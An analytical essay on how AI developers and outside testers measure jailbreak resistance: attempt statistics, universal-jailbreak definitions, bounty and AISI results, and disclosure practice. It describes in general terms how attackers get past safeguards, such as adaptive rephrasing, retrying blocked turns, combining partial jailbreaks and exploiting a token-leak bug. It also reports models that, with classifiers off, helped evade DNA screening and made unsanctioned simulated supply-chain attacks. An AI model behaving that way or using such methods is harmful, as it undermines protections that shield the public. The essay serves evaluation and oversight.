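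Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, $p$, whatever happened on the attempts before it. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.044$, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 16 | 51% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

If attempts were independent, a safeguard could stop more than 95% of them and still let half of all attackers through within 16 tries. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

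The overall figure could be lower because attackers differ in skill. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 44% of attempts and the other nine never succeed, the average is still 4.4%. After 16 attempts each, nearly all the skilled attackers have succeeded and nobody else has, so the overall figure is 10% instead of 51%. It is still 10% after 50 attempts. Uneven skill always lowers the overall figure when $n$ is at least 2, because $(1-p)^n$ is then a convex function of $p$, which makes the average chance of repeated failure higher than the formula implies. This is not very reassuring if the skilled tenth are also the people most able to use what they get.

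Account bans lower it further. If each failed attempt has a chance $b$ of ending the attacker's access, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}.$$

For $p = 0.044$ and $b = 0.1$, that is 32%, no matter how patient the attacker is. But an attacker who can open new accounts gets a fresh chance with each one.

Adaptive attacks, like those of Nasr and colleagues, succeed much more often than a fixed set of test prompts because an attacker who sees a request fail can disguise it differently. The choice of attacks can also change a score greatly. Sol handled 94.3% of severe biology requests safely in its own system card, but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks in a test that OpenAI ran for Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers, and it expected Sol to do badly in the later one because attacker models had written those prompts to beat earlier GPT models.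 Each number describes Sol's behavior on one set of prompts, so neither is its real refusal rate.

One successful jailbreak may also be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required "increases exponentially". This is right if a failure forces the attacker to start over, as a ban might. If the attacker can retry the blocked turn, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns. At a 4.4% success rate per attempt, a 30-turn task would take about 680 attempts on average, which would be tedious by hand but easy to automate. A universal jailbreak would make most of those attempts unnecessary.

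Anthropic calculated the figure for its newer classifiers, 0.005 per thousand queries, by dividing the one high-risk vulnerability its testers found by their 198,000 attempts. The figure indicates how rarely testers discovered a vulnerability, so it doesn't belong in these formulas. Once someone knows about a vulnerability, the next attempt to use it might work most of the time.

Developers can partly address this problem by reporting success rates for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI did this in one test of Astra against adaptive attackers, where the model passed at $n$ attempts only if it withstood all $n$.

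### Whether anyone can test "sufficiently minimize"

As AI Lab Watch pointed out, "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger. Experience won't easily show whether a developer has met the standard. After a catastrophe, the company could say that it had accepted a small risk and been unlucky. A year without a catastrophe would also be little evidence of safety, because it has a probability of 99% if the yearly risk is 1% and 99.99% if the risk is 0.01%.

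OpenAI also introduced its September finding on Astra with the words "we believe". That makes the finding a statement of opinion, so it is harder to enforce a legal ban on misleading statements against it.

The evidence behind the judgement is easier to test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI named three catastrophic cyber scenarios, including a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It also reported that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test. An outsider with enough access could check those numbers, but it is much harder to check how OpenAI got from them to "sufficiently". OpenAI judged the safeguards as a whole to be sufficient even though the monitors missed about one in five of the cyber examples. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have reached the same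 judgement if the monitors had missed two in five.

Developers have decent reasons for flexible wording. Sol's scores of 94.3% and 10.3% show how badly a fixed refusal rate could work as a standard. A company could meet it by choosing easier attacks, while one that kept making its tests harder would appear to get worse. Anthropic also points out that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. In 2025, Anthropic called the question of which protections to apply "far from solved", and a precise promise then might have tied it to measures that soon looked wrong. Some details would also help attackers, which is why OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards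 Report.

These are good reasons not to fix a number years ahead, but weaker reasons to stay vague on the day of release. By then OpenAI should have set the efficacy thresholds its framework calls for, and it could publish many of them without helping anyone bypass the safeguards. Its account of the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found for GPT-5.6 is already specific enough that someone with the right access could try to disprove it. OpenAI named the benchmark, reported that the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after new mitigations, and stated how much computing power it had used on the search.

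## The absence of a universal jailbreak as a test of adequacy

When Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, it relied on a test that developers often use for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Skilled people search for a universal jailbreak, and if they find none, the developer treats that as evidence that the safeguards are adequate. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the searchers counted as success, and on whether an attacker needs a universal jailbreak.

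### Why developers chose this bar

Building a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice could get stuck at any of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a model gives non-experts significant uplift only if it answers the vast majority of their questions in specific detail, and does so reliably, because they can't check the answers themselves. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such a person would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A single leaked answer would therefore do much less harm than a technique that works every time.

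Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a process of $N$ steps. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the best result any of their testers had achieved, and would otherwise get only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. A universal jailbreak would bring it close to 100%. The researchers didn't intend this as a precise estimate. Its weakest assumption is independence, since a technique that works on one question may well work on the next. Someone with nine answers out of ten might also find the last one elsewhere.

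Anthropic also focused on universal jailbreaks because, when it first committed to its ASL-3 Standard, they were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. The company had promised to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. It took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read the promise more strictly.

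### Three definitions

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed harmful information. An attacker who has one effectively has a model without safeguards. AISI uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. FAR.AI defines it numerically. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) required an attack to succeed on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

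| Tester | How many requests must succeed | How good the answers must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its tests | All ten, or all eight in later tests | At least half the score of an unguarded model |
| AISI | "A range" | Accuracy close to a similar model without safeguards |
| FAR.AI | At least 75% of 72 | Relevant, compliant and containing at least half of the listed harmful content |

Because of these differences, one tester could truthfully report no universal jailbreak where another would report one. Suppose a technique has a 90% chance of working on any given question, independently of the others. It would work on all ten of Anthropic's questions only 35% of the time, but it would almost always meet FAR.AI's requirement of 75%. AISI asks for more accurate answers than Anthropic does, so no single definition is the strictest in every respect. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance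 may not reflect the real risk, because the information could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### Anthropic's test with 183 people

Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to the testers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. The testing lasted two months, and the researchers counted 183 testers as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

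The headline figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative, since the researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. However, that estimate relied partly on the testers' own reports of their time, which may have been too high.

To score testers' answers, the researchers collected answers to each question from a model without safety training and used them to list the key information an answer should contain. An automated grader then checked how much of that information each tester had extracted. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the answers from the model without safety training. For most of the program, testers could find out which of their answers had passed and try once more.

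None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. The most successful tester passed on six across all of their reports. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question, and only four passed on the hardest.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers blamed the deployment rather than the classifiers, which is fair when judging how well the classifiers work, but an attacker would still have had the answers. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic recognized failures of this kind as legitimate vulnerabilities.

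The prototype that withstood the 183 people refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too restrictive to deploy. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks and had not yet put it through a comparable human test.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

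Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

For the first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic had opened its February 3 post by saying that its prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack. Ten days later, it added that someone had broken the demonstration system. Both statements were true, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have expected too much of the safeguard.

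The details are somewhat reassuring. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after passing seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth, so applying a "universal" jailbreak to a new question still took work. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed contained less of the listed information than an unguarded model's answers, though this was probably in large part because people moved on as soon as they passed.

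The demonstration was also easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed the flaws they found.

Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with smaller classifiers instead of this version. They were set to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the demonstration implied. The smaller classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype, but those attacks were already known.

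### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems with eight questions each in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
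| Classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version with a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | None at the full detail of an unguarded model |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a large improvement in usability over a prototype that refused nearly half of its traffic. It cost about a fortieth as much to run as the second system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found a single high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

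The evidence that the newest system is also more robust is weaker. Even if each query had been equally likely to reveal a vulnerability in the oldest and newest systems, there would have been about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the fourteen vulnerabilities found across the two. The two-stage version gives another reason for caution, because expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, while the bounty turned up none that answered all eight questions in full detail. Those experts needed automated tools and substantial effort, but a determined attacker might have similar tools and work as hard.

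### What "none found" can establish

It is possible to work out how much the original exercise ruled out. Suppose the 183 testers worked independently and each had the same chance $p$ of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^{183}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{183}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/183}\approx 0.016.$$

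So the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per tester, or about 160 successes among 10,000 such attackers. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the exercise can't show that. To be equally confident that fewer than one attacker in 10,000 would succeed, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 testers, all of whom failed.

The same reasoning applies to time spent testing. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours, and 200 people could put in 1,600 hours in one working day.

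The result of the public demonstration was not very surprising. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, and the four people who passed every question make up 1.2%. Both rates are within the range that the first exercise had left open, even without allowing for any difference between the two systems.

The calculation assumes that the attackers resemble the testers, and they may not. Someone could count as active after 15 queries, so some of the 183 may hardly have tried. If only 40 made a serious effort, the upper bound rises to about 7%. Testers could also get paid for providing half the detail, so they had a reason to stop there. On the other hand, most criminals are probably worse at jailbreaking than the testers, whom Anthropic chose for their experience, and criminals don't get feedback from a grader.

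Real attackers also share their methods, so one attacker's success can lead to others. If 10,000 attackers worked independently and each had only a 0.01% chance of success, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If that person then published the technique, the others could copy it. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, though they usually had to adapt them because developers quickly block well-known prompts. Automation makes the number of human testers even less informative. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

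FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has similar limits. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random, out of more than 100 million possible combinations, and 500 assembled by an expert. None of the random attacks succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. About 300,000 combinations could therefore still work, although many would be near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues use the same statistical rule to set a minimum cost for finding a jailbreak, and they say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

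### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

No search, however long, can prove that no jailbreak exists. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the stronger claim that every finite set of safeguards can be bypassed. NIST publicized this in June 2026 as a mathematical proof. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

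Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with the set of prompts that a policy blocks. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words. For a number $n$ and a blocked prompt $x$, consider this statement:

$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n.$$

There are only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. $T$ must therefore be true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Now suppose that some checker could prove $T$ for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T$. Apart from a fixed amount of code, of length $c$, this program only has to store the number $n$, so its length is about

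$$c+\log_2 n,$$

which is less than $n$ once $n$ is large. A program shorter than $n$ would then output $x$, which contradicts $T$. The checker therefore can't prove $T$ for any of these prompts, even though it is true for infinitely many.

This part of the argument is a version of a known result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but the conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from it. $T$ is about the length of the programs that could print a prompt. A filter can detect a harmful prompt without calculating that length, and Vassilev took $x$ from the prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses every request is also a counterexample to the general claim, because it is a finite safeguard that no prompt can get past. Such a filter would be useless, so the interesting claim is about filters that let legitimate requests through, but the proof doesn't distinguish between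 the two kinds.

That narrower claim is plausible for other reasons. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous, so a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Test results also support the claim. But even if it is true, it means only that some prompt can get past each useful filter. A universal jailbreak has to work on most questions in a domain, and the argument doesn't show how hard it would be to find one.

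If Vassilev's conclusion is right, no developer can honestly promise that its safeguards will stop every attack, and testing could support at most a claim of "none found so far." It doesn't follow that the safeguards are inadequate or that developers should withhold the model. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. For that purpose, knowing that a jailbreak took 30 hours to find is more useful than knowing that one exists.

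### Narrow jailbreaks and combined answers

The absence of a universal jailbreak is a much better test of safeguards against a slow biological project than against a cyberattack. An attacker who gets a model to find one serious flaw and write code to exploit it may need nothing else. Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, which can extract some cyber information in specific circumstances. When Amazon's researchers found a narrow technique for Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. That may well be right, but the reply concerns what the technique unlocked, and it would be just as strong or weak if someone had also found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's proposed severity scores fit the problem better than a yes-or-no test.

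Narrow jailbreaks could matter for biological and chemical weapons too. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a small amount of guidance. For example, a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out without further help. Anthropic thought such threats less likely but admitted some uncertainty.

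Attackers can also combine several partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by combining each tester's reports, but they did not combine reports from different testers. Even the hardest question had four successful reports, so someone holding all 113 could have answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, although no tester had a universal jailbreak. It is less clear how useful those answers were, because the researchers believed that many high-scoring ones had gained marks for their length.

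The scoring threshold also has a large effect. Nine reports passed on more than six questions when half the detail was enough, and none did when the researchers required all of it. Graders also make mistakes. FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognized, and a third of those in biology. At that overall error rate, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, so it would usually fall short of the 75% that FAR.AI requires to count a jailbreak as universal.

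Developers sometimes reply that jailbroken answers are worse than normal ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They were still worried, because the size of the gap suggested that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the loss disappears as models improve. If so, this reply is weakest for the most capable models, where the safeguards matter most.

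### Monitoring and repair

Anthropic's better reply is that a jailbreak has to keep working for weeks. The company pays up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets, and searches past conversations with slower but more powerful classifiers. It estimated it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took less than an hour to train, but it also blocked more harmless biology questions.

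Anthropic still expected universal jailbreaks to appear sometimes. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That could mean 36 to 73 days a year, which few people would guess from the statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. The prediction covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a private one well before the bounty hunters did, but it was judging people it can't observe.

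Losing access after ten days could be a serious setback for someone trying to build a biological weapon over several months. But a cyberattack can be over in less time, and an attacker who already has a working exploit from the model can keep using that exploit after Anthropic fixes the jailbreak.

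## What outside testers check, and what happens to their findings

Anthropic itself estimated how often a public jailbreak would be available and how quickly it could fix one. Outside testers can check claims like these, but the developer controls much of the process. A tester gets access to a model, attacks it and reports the results. The developer then decides what to fix, whether the tester may try again, when to release the model, and often what the public will read about it.

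### From access to publication: GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates to trace one finding from start to finish. On October 26, SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, got access to several versions of the same model. Some had the full safeguards customers would get, one had its biology classifiers switched off, and one had no biological safeguards.

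One of SecureBio's tests asks the model to help get DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The model refused every request with the full safeguards on, but only 2.1% with the classifiers off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped. SecureBio warned that the same help could work for the dangerous sequence.

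SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. These now refused every request, even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2.

The process worked well here. A test of the finished product would have missed the problem because the classifiers hid it. The model's own refusals matter when someone gets past the classifiers or when OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. Without SecureBio, the model might have gone on sale with that protection nearly missing.

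Still, the retest supports only a limited claim. SecureBio repeated the test that had exposed the problem, so OpenAI knew what kind of request the new version would face. SecureBio doesn't list a search for jailbreaks among its kinds of tests, so it's unclear how the model would respond to a skilled attacker. The public couldn't read SecureBio's own account of its findings until 15 days after release.

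### What testers get to see

AISI and four private red teams could watch GPT-5.6's safety systems while attacking the model. OpenAI argues that this let them probe for weak points far more systematically than a customer could. An attacker without this access would probably need longer. But the private teams tested for only a little over a month, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Privileged access is therefore a good way to find out whether a weakness exists, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how soon a criminal would find it.

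The developer may also supply the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes biology tests for which OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and scoring criteria. Experts wrote other criteria, which the testers matched to OpenAI's list of biological risks. A jailbreak that works on questions like these clearly shows that the safeguards have failed, but the tests may well miss a route to serious harm that OpenAI's list leaves out.

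Some outside tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. CAISI received a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less, and its experts used that version whenever the launch version refused a request. This is a sensible way to measure capabilities, but it doesn't show how hard the refusals are to overcome. A true statement that a government body tested a model before release can therefore lead readers to believe, wrongly, that it tested the safeguards.

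### AISI's results up to December 2025

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one whose safeguards it attacked. But the expert effort needed to break biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

This fortyfold rise compares the effort behind only one attack on each of two models. AISI did not name the models, and they may come from different developers, so the result does not show that any company made its own safeguards forty times stronger. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other purposes. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

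AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company put into them. It found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though it had expected that they might. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). A new model won't be better protected simply because it is more capable, and one company's strong safeguards are weak evidence about another's.

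AISI left out the models' names, so customers can't tell whether the model they use is the one that took ten minutes to break or the one that took seven hours. AISI had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. That may help explain its discretion, since a company that disliked the publicity could stop cooperating.

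### GPT-5.5: a fix that AISI could not verify

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

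OpenAI released the model anyway, with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". Its Safety Advisory Group had found that these safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The fix may well have worked, but OpenAI evidently did not require AISI to confirm that before release.

In the next paragraph of the system card, OpenAI describes separate attacks by other outside experts and reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". A hurried reader might wrongly assume that these included AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI did disclose the failed verification, though, and The Decoder reported it together with the jailbreak.

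Even a successful retest might not have settled much. There are two ways to do one. The tester can repeat the old attack, which shows whether the developer has fixed that particular problem, or search for a new attack, which is a better test of the safeguards but takes longer. Suppose that a team needs six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and has the same chance of success in every hour. The chance that it finds nothing in $h$ hours is then

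$$e^{-h/6}.$$

If the fix made no difference, a six-hour search would still find nothing 37% of the time. The team would have to search for 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5%. To be equally confident that the fix had raised the average to at least 60 hours, it would have to search for 180 hours without success. These figures are illustrative, since AISI's six hours was a single result rather than an average, and a team that has already broken a system may be quicker the second time. But they suggest that a quick recheck before a launch can show little more than that the old attack has stopped working.

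### GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI and AISI did better with GPT-5.6, completing several rounds of testing before its July release. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

AISI kept finding jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to its earlier findings, which is stronger evidence of weakness than a single successful attack. It suggests that the fixes left other jailbreaks that the same team could easily find. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and then released the model.

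The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact on public benchmarks. OpenAI got a similar result with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark with that jailbreak and 83.6% without it. These results don't support the hope that jailbreaks make a model much less useful to an attacker.

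An attacker who got past the safeguards could get substantial help with cyberattacks. In AISI's capability tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended networks if it were first given access, but cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

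OpenAI aims only to ensure that "an attacker would need to spend considerable time and effort to discover" ways past its safeguards. AISI's result casts doubt on whether GPT-5.6 met this standard but doesn't show that it failed, because AISI had information that attackers lack. An equally skilled team could test this by attacking the product with only an ordinary customer's access and recording how long it takes to succeed.

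The four private teams began testing on June 3. OpenAI first checked whether each attack produced forbidden answers to several requests, then tried it on long hacking tasks. It gave the highest priority to attacks that still worked on those tasks. This was a reasonable way to sort the findings, but it left OpenAI to judge which were serious. OpenAI's account doesn't name the teams, so readers can't easily ask them whether they agree that OpenAI mitigated all their findings.

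### AISI's tests of the Astra models

AISI's later work on OpenAI's models does not show whether the safeguards have improved, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the September release and published 25 days after it. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from December, reports that both models successfully attacked a simulated company network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. AISI had again disabled the cyber safeguards. The results of both studies make the safeguards more important.

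The evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 comes mainly from OpenAI, whose own tests showed the large rise in refusals. In its safety overview, OpenAI also credits "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", so outsiders contributed, but OpenAI reported the conclusion. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI describes AISI's tests of alignment and of how well overseers can monitor the model. Someone who heard that AISI had tested Astra before release might wrongly conclude that AISI had found its safeguards sound.

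AISI has continued to study other safeguards, and in October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that removing the material was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Researchers whom no developer has invited to test a model have a harder time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, compared the ways of reporting a jailbreak to the main companies. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. This is how things stood in August 2026:

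| Company | Way to report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty program for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Researchers need to be accepted and to sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic (weapons) | A similar bounty program | The same, and the ban on disclosure continues after a fix |
| Anthropic (cyber) | A program for Fable 5, open to anyone without a confidentiality agreement | No payment, and researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
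| Google | A "thumbs-down" button and a legal form inside the product | No place to explain the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |
| Meta | None in its program for reporting security flaws | The program excludes jailbreaks |

The confidentiality terms are broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. If a technique also works on a competitor's model, it isn't clear whether the researcher may warn the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they do.

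These terms can distort the public record without anyone lying. A company that controls disclosure could publicize a bounty in which nobody succeeded and say nothing about one in which somebody did. In February 2025, Anthropic did announce that participants had broken its demonstration system. But when a company reports no successful attacks, readers usually can't tell whether there were none or the company chose not to disclose them.

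Companies also decide how serious a submission is, often using criteria that the researcher can't see. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstand attack has a reason to rate findings as less serious. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listened but disputed the severity of findings, set their own timetable for fixes, and didn't guarantee that they would act. Anthropic's proposed scale for cyber jailbreaks would help, because other experts could apply it to the same jailbreak and compare their scores.

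If a company has no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, some will never reach the people who could fix them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies not to respond, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. It is also possible that the inbox was understaffed, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one unanswered email.

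Google has given a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure program, saying that they need long-term work across several disciplines and that individual reports are not the right way to address them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's quick retraining of a classifier on variations of known attacks supports their argument. Even if the deeper problem takes years to solve, Google could use a report to make the current model harder to misuse.

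### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is clearly necessary. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it, anyone can use it. The model's answers may remain dangerous even after the fix, because instructions for making a weapon would still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

Secrecy also allows better tests. OpenAI would be unlikely to let outsiders read its safety monitor's reasoning if they could publish what they learned. It also gave selected outside experts its scenarios for new biological threats, which it considers too dangerous to publish. It then used their advice to design six new test tasks.

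These are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, but weaker reasons to hide that it succeeded. The public could safely learn whether testers found a universal jailbreak, roughly how long it took, and whether they confirmed the fix. OpenAI disclosed all of this for GPT-5.5 without giving attackers much help. A rule that forbids participants from mentioning even a resolved jailbreak probably protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public.

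Security researchers faced much the same problem with ordinary software. A common solution was to keep a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then let the researcher publish. Since 1988, a coordination center at the Software Engineering Institute has helped researchers and companies arrange this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar independent body for jailbreaks, which would grade each report, warn every affected developer, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the existing center.

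Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many variations of it working. A full description of the jailbreak could therefore still be dangerous when the secrecy period ends. This is a good reason to let researchers publish a general account of what they found and keep the exact method private, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

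A newer approach places outside evaluators inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

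OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay matters most around a release, when customers and regulators form their first view of the model.

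Evaluators with this kind of access could fill some of the gaps in the GPT-5.5 case. They might be able to check whether the version on sale has the same safeguards as the version testers attacked, or whether anyone repeated a failed retest. They could also find out about jailbreaks that bounty participants may not discuss. How much they can report will depend on how the companies use their power to redact.

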